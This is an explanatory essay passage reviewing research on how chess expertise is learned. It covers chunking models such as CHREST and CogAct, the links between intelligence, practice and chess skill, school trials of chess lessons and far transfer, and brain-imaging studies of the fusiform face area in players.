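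Chase and Simon's result for random boards became a textbook finding, although it came from only three players. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments that included random positions. The strongest group remembered more than the weakest in every experiment except Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would do better in at least 12 of 13 experiments less than once in 500 times. Most of the individual experiments missed the effect because it is small and they tested few players. Players rated 400 points higher remember about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one.

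Stronger chess players remember even randomly placed pieces slightly better than weaker players do. Fodor's argument against a special memory for chess relied on their having no such advantage, but his conclusion can still hold. A random board will sometimes contain a familiar group of pieces by chance, and someone who knows more groups will notice more of them. Gobet and Simon report that a computer model of chess memory gets slightly better at random positions as it learns more patterns from real games. They also considered whether stronger players just guess more, but found no sign that those players put more pieces on wrong squares.

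What players learn can be specific to the openings they play. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, tested experts who specialised in different openings. When positions came from their own openings, the experts remembered them and solved problems about as well as players rated roughly 200 points (one standard deviation) higher.

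### How a program builds chunks

The theory of chunks describes what masters have stored, but it also needs a procedure for storing it. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had already written one in 1959, in EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), a program that modelled how people memorise lists of nonsense syllables. Gobet later developed a successor, CHREST, and used it to model chess players. Both programs learn by growing a tree of tests. Each branch tests for a feature, such as a king on a certain square, and leads to a chunk, which contains what the program has learned so far about patterns that pass the test.

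Suppose the tree is empty and the program receives a pattern from a position in which White has castled. The pattern consists of a king on g1, pawns on h2, g2 and f2, and a rook on f1, in that order. No branch fits, so the program adds one for patterns with a king on g1. The chunk at the end of this branch is still empty. When the same pattern comes up again, the program sorts it down the branch and puts the king in the chunk. It adds the three pawns and the rook one at a time on later occasions. Enlarging a chunk in this way is called familiarisation.

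Now suppose that the program receives a similar position in which the pawn has moved from h2 to h3. The king is still on g1, so the program sorts the position down the same branch and compares it with the chunk. The pawn is in the wrong place. The program therefore adds a further branch, with a test for a pawn on h3, and starts a separate chunk there. This is discrimination. From then on, the program can tell the two positions apart, and the new chunk grows in the same way as the old one. (In practice, the program also has to learn each piece on its square before it can add that piece to a chunk, so it needs more examples than this.)

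To remember the original position, the program only has to keep one pointer to the chunk in short-term memory, and that pointer retrieves all five pieces. A chunk can also link to other information, such as a plan that often works in positions of this kind. These links would explain how masters think of good moves so quickly.

According to Gobet, the main weakness of the early theory was its assumption that even experts need about eight seconds to store a new chunk in long-term memory. Experiments showed that they are faster. Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that chunks players often meet in slightly different versions develop into templates. A template has a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. For the castled king, the core might be the king, the rook and two of the pawns, and a slot could record whether the third pawn is on h2 or h3. Filling a slot takes a fraction of a second,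 because the player doesn't need to build anything new. Templates would also help explain how Chase and Simon's master remembered so many groups of pieces.

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch offered a different explanation in 1995, called long-term working memory. They think experts learn to store new information directly in long-term memory, together with cues for retrieving it. A chess expert might have something like a mental board whose squares can take any piece. But if experts could fill such a board quickly, they should also remember random positions well. In the experiments Gobet and Simon collected, even the strongest groups correctly placed only two to about eight of the 20 or more pieces in a random position. Experts do gain a larger advantage when they have up to a minute to study the position, so they may well have such a board but need longer to fill it.

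Nobody can count a master's chunks directly, so the estimates come from models. Computer simulations in the 1970s suggested about 50,000. Gobet and Campitelli (2002), in *Intelligence and chess*, put the number at more than 100,000, and *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* puts it at over 300,000. The procedure doesn't have to be fast to reach these numbers. CogAct, the program described in the last of these papers, belongs to the same family of programs and takes ten seconds of simulated time to create a chunk. At that rate, 300,000 chunks would take about 830 hours, plus the time needed to enlarge them. People commonly practice and study for about 10,000 hours before they reach a high level.

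### Is chunking a general learning mechanism?

This procedure is not specific to chess. EPAM first learned nonsense syllables, and it reproduced some typical human errors, such as confusing syllables that look alike. MOSAIC, a related program, models how children acquire grammar. Experts in other subjects also show the kind of memory that chunks would produce. Skilled bridge players, electronics technicians and programmers remember meaningful material from their own fields better than novices do, but lose most or all of this advantage when the material is scrambled.

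The program CogAct is the most direct attempt to show that one procedure can learn very different things. Its designers, Dmitry Bennett and Fernand Gobet, call chunking "a serious candidate for a general learning mechanism". They started with small artificial problems, such as the exclusive-or function (true if exactly one of two inputs is 1) and recognising "Liverpool" with extra or wrong letters. They then used the same program, with the same settings, on literature, music and chess.

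CogAct learned from samples of six authors' work and then had to identify the writer of each of 60 new passages. It got 41 right, where guessing would get about 10. It did badly with James Joyce, attributing three of the five passages from *Finnegans Wake* to Shakespeare. In music, it identified the composer of 42 out of 60 pieces, where guessing among the four composers would get about 15. In chess, it had to identify whether a position came from the French Defence or the Sicilian Defence, two ways for Black to begin a game. The paper reports 53 correct answers out of 61, although its description of the method gives 57 test positions.

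CHREST had done about as well on these two openings, using features that a strong player had designed for it, one of which directed the program's attention to pieces under attack. CogAct didn't use such features, so they can't have been essential to the task. But its designers still made choices for each subject. They gave it text in phrases of 20 words, and they moved all the music into the same key and left out the rhythm. They divided each chess position into rows of eight squares so that the chunks wouldn't become too large.

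Because CogAct learns from one row at a time, it can't form a chunk that covers two rows. The castled king and its pawns take up two rows, as does a typical chain of pawns, and these were among the most common chunks that Chase and Simon found in the master they studied. CogAct could still do well because the two openings often leave Black's pawns in recognisably different places within a single row. Its result shows that a program can learn to classify openings by chunking, but it is only weak evidence that the program learns the same patterns as chess players.

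In music, Bennett and Gobet compared CogAct more closely with people. Six piano students listed the pieces they had studied or listened to, and the researchers trained a separate copy of CogAct on each student's list. The students and their copies then named the composers of excerpts from pieces the students had not listed. CogAct's first choice matched the student's in 48 of 123 cases, and random choices would have matched in about 31. An artificial neural network, which learns by adjusting the strengths of connections rather than by building a tree of chunks, matched in 51.

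The paper accepts that for results like these "any algorithm strong enough would do the job". This weakens the case for chunking in particular, but not for general learning, because the neural network was not specialised for music either. The detailed evidence from memory experiments, such as the pauses between pieces and the confusion of similar syllables, is a better reason to think people learn by chunking.

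Neither kind of evidence shows whether people have one chunking mechanism or several that work the same way. CogAct builds one tree for the positions, scores or texts and another for their names.

### What chunking leaves to other mechanisms

CogAct's designers deliberately left out learning that depends on verbal reasoning or logic, but much of a beginner's early learning is of this kind. A knight has 336 possible moves on an empty board, counting every starting square and every destination. A beginner who understands one sentence from a teacher can work out all of them, including moves from squares where they have never seen a knight, while a program that only stored patterns would have to encounter each move separately.

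Chunking also seems to depend on some of this earlier learning. When Chase and Simon's three players copied a position that remained in view, they tended to group pieces by the same relations. They grouped a piece with a non-adjacent piece it defended more than twice as often as expected by chance, and the beginner did so as often as the master. To see that a bishop defends a knight on the other side of the board, a player has to know how bishops move, and must have learned that by some means other than chunking.

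The more general lessons of the game are even harder to explain. Players remember mirror images of real positions less well than the originals, which suggests that a chunk represents certain pieces on certain squares. If so, a chunk for the knight fork on c7 wouldn't help a player anywhere else on the board. There are 1,672 ways to arrange a knight, a king and a rook so that the knight attacks both other pieces at once. Beginners need a lot of practice before they stop missing forks, but they surely don't need to learn all 1,672 separately.

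Gobet and Simon suggest that players could need fewer chunks. Strong players may have chunks for pairs of squares a knight's move apart, whatever is standing on them. There are only 168 such pairs, and a player who knew them all could construct any knight fork from two pairs that share a square. But chunks about knights would still not explain how a player learns the broader lesson about making two threats when the opponent has only one reply, which applies to pawns and queens too.

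Looking ahead raises a similar difficulty. Gobet and Campitelli say that an expert must acquire patterns, link them to moves and plans, and use them while searching. Familiar patterns can suggest a move to consider and help a player judge the resulting position. But a tree of chunks doesn't keep the imagined position separate from the real one. Cosmides and Tooby propose that a scope syntax keeps the two apart.

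Specialised mechanisms may therefore handle the rules and the imagined moves. The patterns are harder to attribute to a specialised mechanism, because chunking works equally well for chess pieces, chords and words. If a single mechanism does the chunking for all of them, people have a general learning ability, even if it couldn't learn chess on its own.

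## Do intelligence scores and transfer reveal a general learner?

If people learn chess with a general learning ability that is stronger in some people than in others, those who learn chess quickly should also learn other things quickly. If that ability also gets stronger with use, learning chess should make people better at other subjects. Psychologists have tested the first prediction by comparing players' chess skill with their intelligence scores, and the second by teaching children chess and then testing their mathematics.

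### Chess skill and intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the statistical factor that summarises these correlations *g*, and an IQ score from a full set of tests comes close to measuring it. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies of 1,779 people to measure how closely scores on such tests are related to chess skill.

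The average correlation between ability and skill was .24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it shows that about 6 per cent of the variance in skill is associated with differences in ability. If ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points, a player with an IQ of 115 would typically be rated about 48 points higher than one with an IQ of 100, and would expect to score 0.57 points per game against that player, compared with 0.5 between equally rated players.

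| Ability or group | Correlation with chess skill | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | .24 | .18 to .30 |
| Acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary | .22 | .11 to .32 |
| Short-term memory | .25 | .13 to .37 |
| Processing speed | .24 | .08 to .39 |
| Fluid reasoning, young players | .32 | .25 to .38 |
| Fluid reasoning, adults | .11 | −.01 to .22 |
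| Fluid reasoning, unranked players | .32 | .27 to .38 |
| Fluid reasoning, ranked players | .14 | .02 to .25 |
| Any test using numbers | .35 | .30 to .40 |
| Any test using words | .19 | .08 to .28 |
| Any test using shapes or space | .13 | .05 to .20 |

Among intelligence tests, numerical tests predict chess skill best and spatial tests predict it worst, with a spatial correlation of only .03 in adults. If people learned chess mainly through a mechanism for spatial relations, one might expect spatial tests to predict skill best. Numerical tests may do so because they and chess both involve working through a sequence of steps. Roland Grabner of the University of Graz suggests that players who are good with numbers use that strength to calculate moves.

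This is only weak evidence against the spatial explanation. Copying a pattern with coloured blocks, a common spatial test, may not measure the mechanism that keeps track of where things are. And if that mechanism works about equally well in everybody, it can't explain why some people play better than others, even if every player depends on it.

Most of these studies tested people who already played, so they don't show whether ability came before skill. Gobet and Campitelli describe a study from Zaire that gives better evidence on this. The researchers gave 90 children of about 14 a set of 18 short tests and randomly assigned them to a chess class or a control class for a year. Five of the tests, including one of spatial aptitude and two of numerical ability, predicted how well the children in the chess class would play at the end. With 18 tests, chance alone would produce about one such result.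 So some abilities that people have before they learn chess do seem to help them learn it.

### Why the link looks weaker among strong players

Anders Ericsson argued that experts gradually come to rely on what they have learned instead of their general abilities, so intelligence stops mattering at high levels of skill. This fits the idea that masters recognise familiar chunks where beginners have to reason. It also fits some of Burgoyne and colleagues' results. In samples with an average rating of at least 2000, the correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning was −.10, which could easily be due to chance.

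But the way researchers choose their samples can also weaken a correlation. If everyone in a study plays at nearly the same level, there are few differences in skill for intelligence to explain. When researchers select people by rating, the correlation they should expect is roughly

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation among players in general and u is the standard deviation of ratings in the sample divided by the standard deviation among players in general. In the ranked samples the standard deviation was 148, compared with 200 for the rating system as a whole, so u is 0.74. A correlation of .32 would then shrink to about .24. The actual figure for ranked players was .14, so on these numbers the narrow range of ratings explains less than half of the drop.

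The rest might be the effect Ericsson described, but Burgoyne and colleagues couldn't separate it from two other differences. All the adults in the fluid-reasoning studies were ranked, while most of the children weren't. The researchers also used ratings to measure ranked players' skill, but nearly always used a chess test for unranked players.

Large databases can have the same problem. Vaci, Gula and Bilalić (2014), in *Restricting range restricts conclusions*, compared the International Chess Federation's rating list with the German federation's. Each had about 120,000 players in 2008, but their ratings overlapped only between the best Germans and the weakest players on the international list. Players typically joined the international list with a rating of about 1900, some at around age ten. A study that used only the international list would therefore miss most of the learning.

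In samples of strong players, intelligence can even appear to be a disadvantage. In *Does Chess Need Intelligence?*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2007) studied 57 children from school chess clubs in Oxfordshire. The children took four parts of a standard IQ test, kept practice diaries for about half a year, and then took chess tests. Age and gender explained around 40 per cent of the differences in skill. Adding IQ raised this to about 55 per cent, and adding practice raised it to 86 per cent on a test of rules and puzzles. Practice was the best predictor, but IQ still made a small difference on that test after the researchers allowed for practice. Repeating strings of digits and quickly spotting symbols predicted skill better than copying block patterns did.

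Of the 57 children, 23 were boys who regularly played in competitions. Their average IQ was 133, compared with 114 for the other children, but within this group, boys with higher IQs tended to have lower ratings (a correlation of −.51). They also tended to have practised less (−.44), and boys who had practised less tended to have lower ratings (the correlation between practice and rating was .69). Given these three correlations, the correlation between IQ and rating among boys who had practised equally would be about −.32, which could easily arise by chance in a group of 23.

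Bilalić and colleagues suggest that less intelligent boys had to practise more to reach the same level. Children who were neither especially bright nor especially hard-working had probably given up competitive chess or never started, so the remaining players with ordinary IQs would mostly have practised a lot. If the group had been selected purely by rating, this should shrink the correlation between IQ and rating but not reverse it. Some of the negative result is therefore probably due to chance or to how the boys came to play in competitions. The same boys' IQs correlated at only −.21 with their scores on the puzzle test.

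### Practice and the speed of learning

A player's current strength depends on how much they have practised as well as how fast they learn. Every master in a survey of Argentine players had practised for at least 3,000 hours, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice*. But practice didn't guarantee success. Guillermo Campitelli, who carried out the survey with Gobet, became interested in the subject because many players had achieved much more than he had with much less practice.

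The kind of practice matters too. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) followed 44,213 players on Chess.com, who spent more than 90 per cent of their time there playing games. Activities closer to deliberate practice, which aims to improve a particular part of a player's game, were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement per hour. The players chose how to practise, so those who studied may also have been more determined to improve.

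Starting age also seems to matter. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study in which players who started at 12 or younger had a 24 per cent chance of becoming international masters or grandmasters, compared with 2 per cent for those who started later. Two studies found that early starters had higher ratings even after accounting for training. These results could come from a specialised mechanism that learns best in childhood, as many people think the language faculty does. They could also come from a general learner that slows with age, or from parents starting their most promising children early.

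Testing whether some people learn more from the same practice requires following players over time. In *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, Vaci, Edelsbrunner, Stern and colleagues (2019) tracked the ratings of 90 Austrian players from 1994 to 2016. With the same amount of practice, the more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age. This is closer to what we would expect from a general learning ability than a correlation between IQ and current rating is, because it concerns how much people gain from experience.

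In *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*, Wiesend (2022) disputes this result, objecting that the players had volunteered through announcements offering them information about their intelligence. Their numerical scores clustered around 98 and 126, which suggests that two different groups volunteered. Wiesend also objects that the researchers counted tournament games as practice and used the results of a single intelligence test for the whole 22 years. The last objection seems fairly weak, because IQ compares people with others of the same age, and an adult's standing in that comparison tends to be stable.

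Wiesend's most serious objection is that the analysis treated different ratings of the same player as if they came from different people. If strong players played 60 games a year, weak players played 20, and nobody improved, such an analysis would still suggest that playing more games makes people stronger. Wiesend applied what he took to be the same method to 90 randomly chosen German players and found a large apparent benefit from playing more games. When he allowed for each player's own level and progress, the benefit disappeared in adults.

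The journal decided that the paper needed no correction. Wiesend had no intelligence scores for the German players, so he couldn't check whether the advantage of intelligent players would also disappear. But it would be unwise to rely much on the Austrian result until someone reanalyses the original data with separate curves for each player.

### What g might be

Even if intelligent people learn chess faster, this wouldn't show that they have a general learner. The general intelligence factor, g, summarises differences between people, and very different kinds of mind would produce it.

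Charles Spearman, the psychologist who identified g in 1904, came to think of it as something like a mental energy that every task draws on. If every task relies on a single process, and that process works better in some people than in others, scores on all mental tests will be correlated. A general learner could be such a process.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that overlapping processes would produce the same pattern. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes of equal importance, and each test depends on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or .5. With ten tests, the chance that a given process contributes to all of them is 1 in 1,024, so probably no process contributes to every test, but a statistician who analysed the scores would still find a strong g.

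Abilities might also strengthen each other as people develop, as Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from reading, for example, and reading then adds to the child's vocabulary. In the simplest case, there are two abilities, x and y:

x = a + m × y

y = b + m × x

Here a and b are the levels the abilities would reach separately, and m is how much each raises the other. Solving the equations gives x = (a + m × b) / (1 − m²), and the same for y with a and b exchanged. If a and b are independent and vary equally across people, the correlation between x and y is 2m / (1 + m²). When m is 0.25, this is about 0.47, even though a and b are uncorrelated.

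A mind made entirely of specialised mechanisms could therefore produce g. In *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* (Scientific American), psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman adds that harmful mutations or developmental problems could affect many mechanisms at once. He thinks g very probably has more than one cause.

A general learner need not show up in g. If everyone had an equally good one, it would contribute nothing to the differences between people's scores. Similarly, legs are important for running, but the number of legs a person has explains almost none of the differences in how fast people run, because nearly everybody has two.

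### An adaptation to novelty?

In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation*, the evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa (2004) suggests that general intelligence is one more module, a mental mechanism specialized for solving novel problems. He accepts every module proposed by Cosmides and Tooby, but thinks they never explain how a bundle of narrow mechanisms would produce a general ability. Tooby laughed and said he didn't know when Kaufman asked him at a conference in 2006 what he made of general intelligence.

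On this view, our ancestors seldom needed general intelligence, because they relied on older modules to decide what to eat and whom to trust. They needed it for unusual problems, such as when a severe drought removed their usual food or a flood cut someone off from the band. It matters so much now only because people live among books, cars and computers. Kanazawa therefore predicts that intelligent people should be better at evolutionarily novel problems, but no better at familiar ones such as choosing a mate or noticing a cheat.

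Chess is a novel problem, and intelligent people are somewhat better at it, but nearly every theory of intelligence would predict that. Kanazawa's theory is also more compatible with a general learner than its title suggests. Novelty isn't a subject matter in Margolis and Laurence's sense, so a single mechanism that learned about droughts, floods and chess would be a general learner.

Kanazawa describes the last ice ages as extraordinarily stable, which is hard to reconcile with the climate records that Chiappe and MacDonald cite. Like Koenigshofer, Kaufman doubts that selection could act on rare, one-off problems. He thinks general intelligence more likely evolved to deal with any situation too complex or unpredictable for the existing modules, including familiar ones such as life in a large social group. If so, general intelligence should help with familiar problems as well as novel ones.

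Kaufman and three colleagues tested this in 2011 using a task that Cosmides had made famous as evidence for modules. In the original version, devised by Peter Wason, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and have to check a rule such as "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other". They need to turn over the cards showing A and 7, because an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Only about 10 to 20 per cent of people choose both. More than 75 per cent solve a version set in a familiar situation.

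Kaufman's team used 70 problems set in short stories. Some had arbitrary rules, such as that diet soda must be in a purple container. Others were about precautions, such as wearing a wetsuit to surf in cold water, and the rest were about cheating in social exchange. As Cosmides would expect, many more people solved the precaution and exchange problems than the arbitrary ones. But people with higher g were more accurate on all three kinds, and people who were good at one kind tended to be good at the others.

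This is inconclusive evidence against Kanazawa's second prediction, because the participants had to read each story and work out what the question meant, and reading is evolutionarily novel. Intelligent people might do better on a written problem about cheating without being any better at noticing real cheats. Kaufman's team also found that g did not predict how fast people answered. Kaufman takes this to mean that modules may contribute more to speed, and explicit reasoning more to accuracy.

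The result also does not favour a general learner over a group of specialised mechanisms. Kanazawa himself points out that if general intelligence (g) is built from modules, as Cosmides and Tooby think, people with better modules should also have higher g. Their theory therefore predicts what Kaufman's team found.

### Does learning chess help with anything else?

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of mental ability. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (2025) found that players were better than non-players at planning and at resisting tempting wrong answers. Neither comparison can show whether chess improves these abilities, because bright people may be more likely to take up chess and stick with it. To measure the effect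 of chess, researchers have to assign some people to learn it and others not to.

Psychologists look for far transfer, which is improvement on a task only loosely related to the one a person has practised. Near transfer is improvement on a closely related task, as when somebody who can drive one car can soon drive another. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that transfer depends on how much two tasks have in common. If they were right, learning chess should help a lot with other versions of chess and very little with fractions.

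Studies in schools seem to show a larger benefit from chess than this. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, combined 24 studies with 2,788 young people who learned chess and 2,433 who didn't. The chess groups did better by 0.34 standard deviations overall, 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. The overall advantage would put the average chess pupil ahead of about 63 per cent of the comparison group. Longer courses tended to have larger effects.

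But none of the 24 studies had the design Sala and Gobet consider ideal. Such a study would assign children at random, test them before and after, and compare the chess group with two others, one that did nothing special and one that did some other new activity. Children may try harder on a test because they have enjoyed something new, or because their teachers expect them to improve. A group that learns another new game would get these benefits too, so only an advantage over that group would show that chess itself had helped.

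When Sala and Gobet reviewed the evidence again in 2017, one study had compared chess with another activity, and the advantage of chess was only 0.10 standard deviations. More studies had compared music lessons with another activity. Music pupils were 0.25 standard deviations ahead of children who did nothing special, but only 0.03 ahead of children who did another activity. For working-memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. This training did improve performance on other memory tasks by nearly half a standard deviation, as one would expect if near transfer is common and far transfer is rare.

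The largest trial of chess lessons took place in England (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2018, *Does Teaching Children How to Play Cognitively Demanding Games Improve Their Educational Attainment?*). It included 4,009 pupils in 100 schools (Education Endowment Foundation, *Chess in Primary Schools*). The researchers randomly assigned whole schools, rather than individual pupils, to have chess lessons or go without (ISRCTN, *Chess in schools and community*). Children aged nine and ten in the chess schools had a year of lessons during the school day, usually in place of music or physical education, while the other schools carried on as normal. The main test was the pupils' national mathematics exam a year after the lessons ended, and the researchers found no evidence that chess had improved their results.

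*School Chess Fails PR Test*, an article on Chess.com, objects that 30 hours of lessons was too little to expect a change in exam results, and that earlier studies had usually tested children soon after their lessons ended. Both points are fair, and the trial can't rule out a short-lived benefit or a benefit from several years of chess. But many of the earlier studies that seemed to show a benefit also used short courses, and their results could be due to enthusiasm that would have worn off by the time of an exam as late as the trial's.

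Two other randomised studies are more encouraging. In Zaire, the chess class did better than the control class on tests of numerical and verbal ability after a year. In the United States, *Can Chess Improve Math Skills?* (2026) reports on 42 classrooms in four schools with many pupils from low-income families. The chess classes had 32 weekly lessons, and the teachers explicitly connected the game with patterns, geometry and graphs. Both groups improved, and the chess classes' advantage fell just short of statistical significance (p-values between .06 and .08).

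Some year groups in the American trial did significantly better on some topics, but dividing the results by year and topic makes it more likely that researchers will find a difference by chance. Even if the benefit was real, it might not be far transfer. A child who learns about graphs by marking squares on a chessboard has had a lesson about graphs, and a teacher could give the same lesson with a street map.

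### What a lack of transfer shows

Far transfer from chess is therefore probably small, and may not exist. Sala and Gobet see this as support for the theory that players learn chunks, because recognizing a familiar arrangement of pawns doesn't help with arithmetic. But a general learner could also learn those chunks.

The results do count against the idea that a general learner gets better at learning with practice. People who want schools to teach chess often assume something like this, but a general learner could learn about many subjects throughout a person's life without getting any better at learning.

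A large benefit from chess lessons would not prove that people have a general learner either. Chess might improve a specialised mechanism that is also useful in mathematics, such as one for number or space. It might also teach children to sit still and check their answers. These would be good reasons to teach chess, but they would be weak evidence about how children learn it.

A better test would be whether learning chess makes people faster at learning a second, unfamiliar game. Researchers could take adults who have never played strategy games and teach half of them chess for 100 hours and the other half the piano. Both groups would then learn new games that differ in how much they share with chess, which might include one with pieces that move around a board, one with only cards, and one with no opponent. If chess helped only with the board game, it would probably have improved something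 specific to space or to moving pieces. If chess helped with all three and the piano didn't, the players would have learned something more general about games. Researchers could conclude that the benefit was more general still only if chess also helped people learn something that wasn't a game.

Animals can get better at learning. In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which hid food. At first the monkeys needed many attempts to learn which object to choose, but eventually a single attempt was almost always enough. If they found food they chose the same object again, and if not they switched. They had become better at learning, but only for this kind of problem.

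*No level up!* reviews studies of human experts working outside their own speciality, in medicine, political science and the design of experiments. When experts can't use their specialised knowledge, they seem to fall back on more general methods and lose some but not all of their advantage. However, these experts had long educations in related subjects, so they may have learned the general methods separately.

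If learning chess did help people learn unrelated things, they might only have picked up a useful habit, such as going over their mistakes, which some other mechanism would have had to learn. This would still be a problem for the view that all learning takes place inside separate modules, because a habit learned in one subject would be guiding learning in others. Finding no such benefit would be much less informative, because a general learner might not improve with use.

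## What does the brain show as chess skill is acquired?

If people learn chess using a brain mechanism that evolved for another task, chess practice might change how the region that performs that task responds. Researchers have looked for such a change mainly in the fusiform face area, a small region on the underside of the brain that responds more strongly to faces than to other things. Most use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which gives a rough estimate of each region's activity from changes in blood oxygen.

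### Faces or expertise?

The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues named the region in 1997 and argued that it is a module for recognising faces. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues thought faces might simply be the things people have the most practice telling apart. Most people know thousands of faces but couldn't tell one robin from another. In Gauthier's view, the region serves visual expertise of any kind, so a birdwatcher's should respond to birds and a car enthusiast's to cars.

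Gauthier's team reported in 2000 that the fusiform face area also responds to objects that people are expert at recognizing. *Expert individuation of objects increases activation in the fusiform face area of children* (James and James, 2012) reported a similar effect. Other studies have had mixed results, and critics point out that cars, birds and butterflies have something like a face. Chess positions don't, although knights do, so chess is a useful test of whether expertise alone produces the response.

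If the region is only for faces, learning chess should not change how it responds to a chessboard, and players must store what they learn somewhere else. If it supports expertise, its response to chess should grow with skill. But even then it would not provide a general learning ability, because it would only help people recognise what they see, not learn why a knight fork wins a rook.

### Chess players in the scanner

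Bilalić (2013), in *Fusiform Face Area in Chess Expertise*, scanned 12 experts with an average rating of 2116 and 14 novices while they judged whether each picture of a face, a single chess piece or a full position was the same as the one before. In both groups, the fusiform face area responded by far the most strongly to faces. Its response to full positions was stronger in experts than in novices (p = .039), but the groups did not differ on faces or single pieces. In a second experiment, eight experts and eight novices looked at pairs of pieces and either identified one of them or said whether it was giving check, and again the groups did not differ. Bilalić's *Revisiting the Role of the Fusiform Face Area in Expertise* (2016) reports the same contrast between positions and single pieces, using a more sensitive analysis that covers the pattern of activity within the region as well as its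 average level.

The expertise view didn't quite predict this. Telling a bishop from a knight is the chess task most like telling two people apart, yet it produced no effect. Bilalić concludes that the region combines the parts of a complicated scene into a whole. That would explain the results, but it revises the expertise view to fit them, so it needs a separate test.

Bartlett, Boggan and Krawczyk (2013), in *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess*, found no effect of expertise in the face region, which responded about equally in masters and weaker players. The 11 masters had an average rating of 2469, about 350 points above Bilalić's experts. The comparison group consisted of six novices and five weak tournament players. Everyone looked at real positions, randomly arranged boards, faces, objects and outdoor scenes, and pressed buttons when a picture was repeated. The masters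 were right about real positions 98 per cent of the time and the others 84 per cent, so skill did help with the task. The study included the players from a smaller study that the same laboratory published in 2011, which also found no effect, so the two count as one null result.

All these studies are very small. The difference Bilalić found for full positions works out at about 0.87 standard deviations. If that is its true size, a study with 11 players in each group would detect it only about half the time, and a study with eight in each group little more than a third of the time. The negative results are therefore weak evidence that there is no effect. The positive result isn't strong evidence either, because small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size.

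Both laboratories found that the region responded more to random boards than to real ones. Bartlett and colleagues found this whatever the player's skill. In a 2011 study by Bilalić and others, experts showed this difference in five of six conditions, and novices did not show it. This is odd, because if the region recognised familiar chunks, it should respond more to real positions, which contain many more of them.

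Bartlett and colleagues suggest that masters who see a scrambled board search hard for any structure in it, which would involve areas at the front and sides of the brain that deal with attention and working memory. In one of these areas, on the left side, the masters' signal rose from 0.65 per cent for real boards to 0.99 per cent for random ones, while weaker players' signal rose from 0.69 to 0.82 per cent. Players whose face region responded especially strongly to random boards also tended to have larger increases in some of the frontal areas. The face region may therefore have been responding to effort and attention, in which case its activity is weak evidence of where players store their chess knowledge.

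The left parahippocampal gyrus, a region involved in long-term memory, is a better candidate for storing chunks. It responded more strongly to real positions in masters than in weaker players (0.27 against 0.06 per cent), but not to random positions (0.18 against 0.16 per cent).

### Seeing the board as a whole

People find it hard to judge one half of a face while ignoring the other. A new chin under a familiar pair of eyes makes the eyes seem to change too. Psychologists take this as a sign that people process faces as wholes. In *Chess Masters Show a Hallmark of Face Processing With Chess*, Boggan, Bartlett and Krawczyk (2012) looked for the same effect in chess.

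Participants saw faces and chess positions in alternation and compared each picture with the previous one of its kind. Lichess' *Science of Chess* explains that they had to judge only whether the bottom half had changed. On some trials both halves had changed or neither had, so the top half suggested the right answer. On others only one half had changed, so the top half suggested the wrong answer. Someone who could ignore the top half would do equally well on both kinds of trial.

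When the top half was misleading, everyone did worse with faces, but only the experts, rated from about 1900 to 2700, did worse with chess. ScienceBlog's *Chess experts help researchers understand how we see the world* reports that recreational players resembled novices in this respect.

The result supports the idea that practice can produce a way of seeing that people normally use for faces, but it doesn't show that the same mechanism is responsible. A bishop in the top half of the board may attack a rook in the bottom half, and a player who has learned to notice this will have trouble ignoring the bishop. Chunks that extend across the middle of the board would also make it hard to ignore one half.

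Experts who had taken up chess younger also showed a smaller effect with faces, perhaps because chess had taken over some of the capacity that would otherwise have gone to faces. If so, one might expect starting age to be related to the size of the effect with chess too, but it was not. Children who start early may also differ from other children in many ways.

### The rest of the brain

Areas outside the face region respond to chess at least as clearly. *It Takes Two* (2011) reports that identifying a chess piece produced more activity towards the back and sides of the brain than identifying a simple shape. One of these areas, the posterior middle temporal gyrus, also helps people recognise tools and know how to use them. This overlap makes some sense, because a chess piece, like a tool, matters for what it can do.

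Some evidence also supports Barrett and Kurzban's suggestion that chess draws on mechanisms for dealing with other people. *Neural correlates of chess expertise* (Williams, Palace and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of experienced players in which chess, empathy and reasoning about other minds all involved the right temporo-parietal junction, an area above and behind the ear. But *The temporo-parietal junction contributes to global gestalt perception* (2013) found that this area was more active in experts than in novices even when they were only comparing pictures of chess positions, and attributes this to seeing the parts of a scene as a whole. Activity in this area therefore doesn't show whether a player is thinking about the opponent or just looking at the board.

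Williams and colleagues reviewed 18 imaging studies and found differences between stronger and weaker players in many regions, including the thalamus and the caudate nucleus, both deep in the brain. They warn that many samples are small and that the methods vary too much for easy comparison. Small studies that compare so many regions will find some differences by chance.

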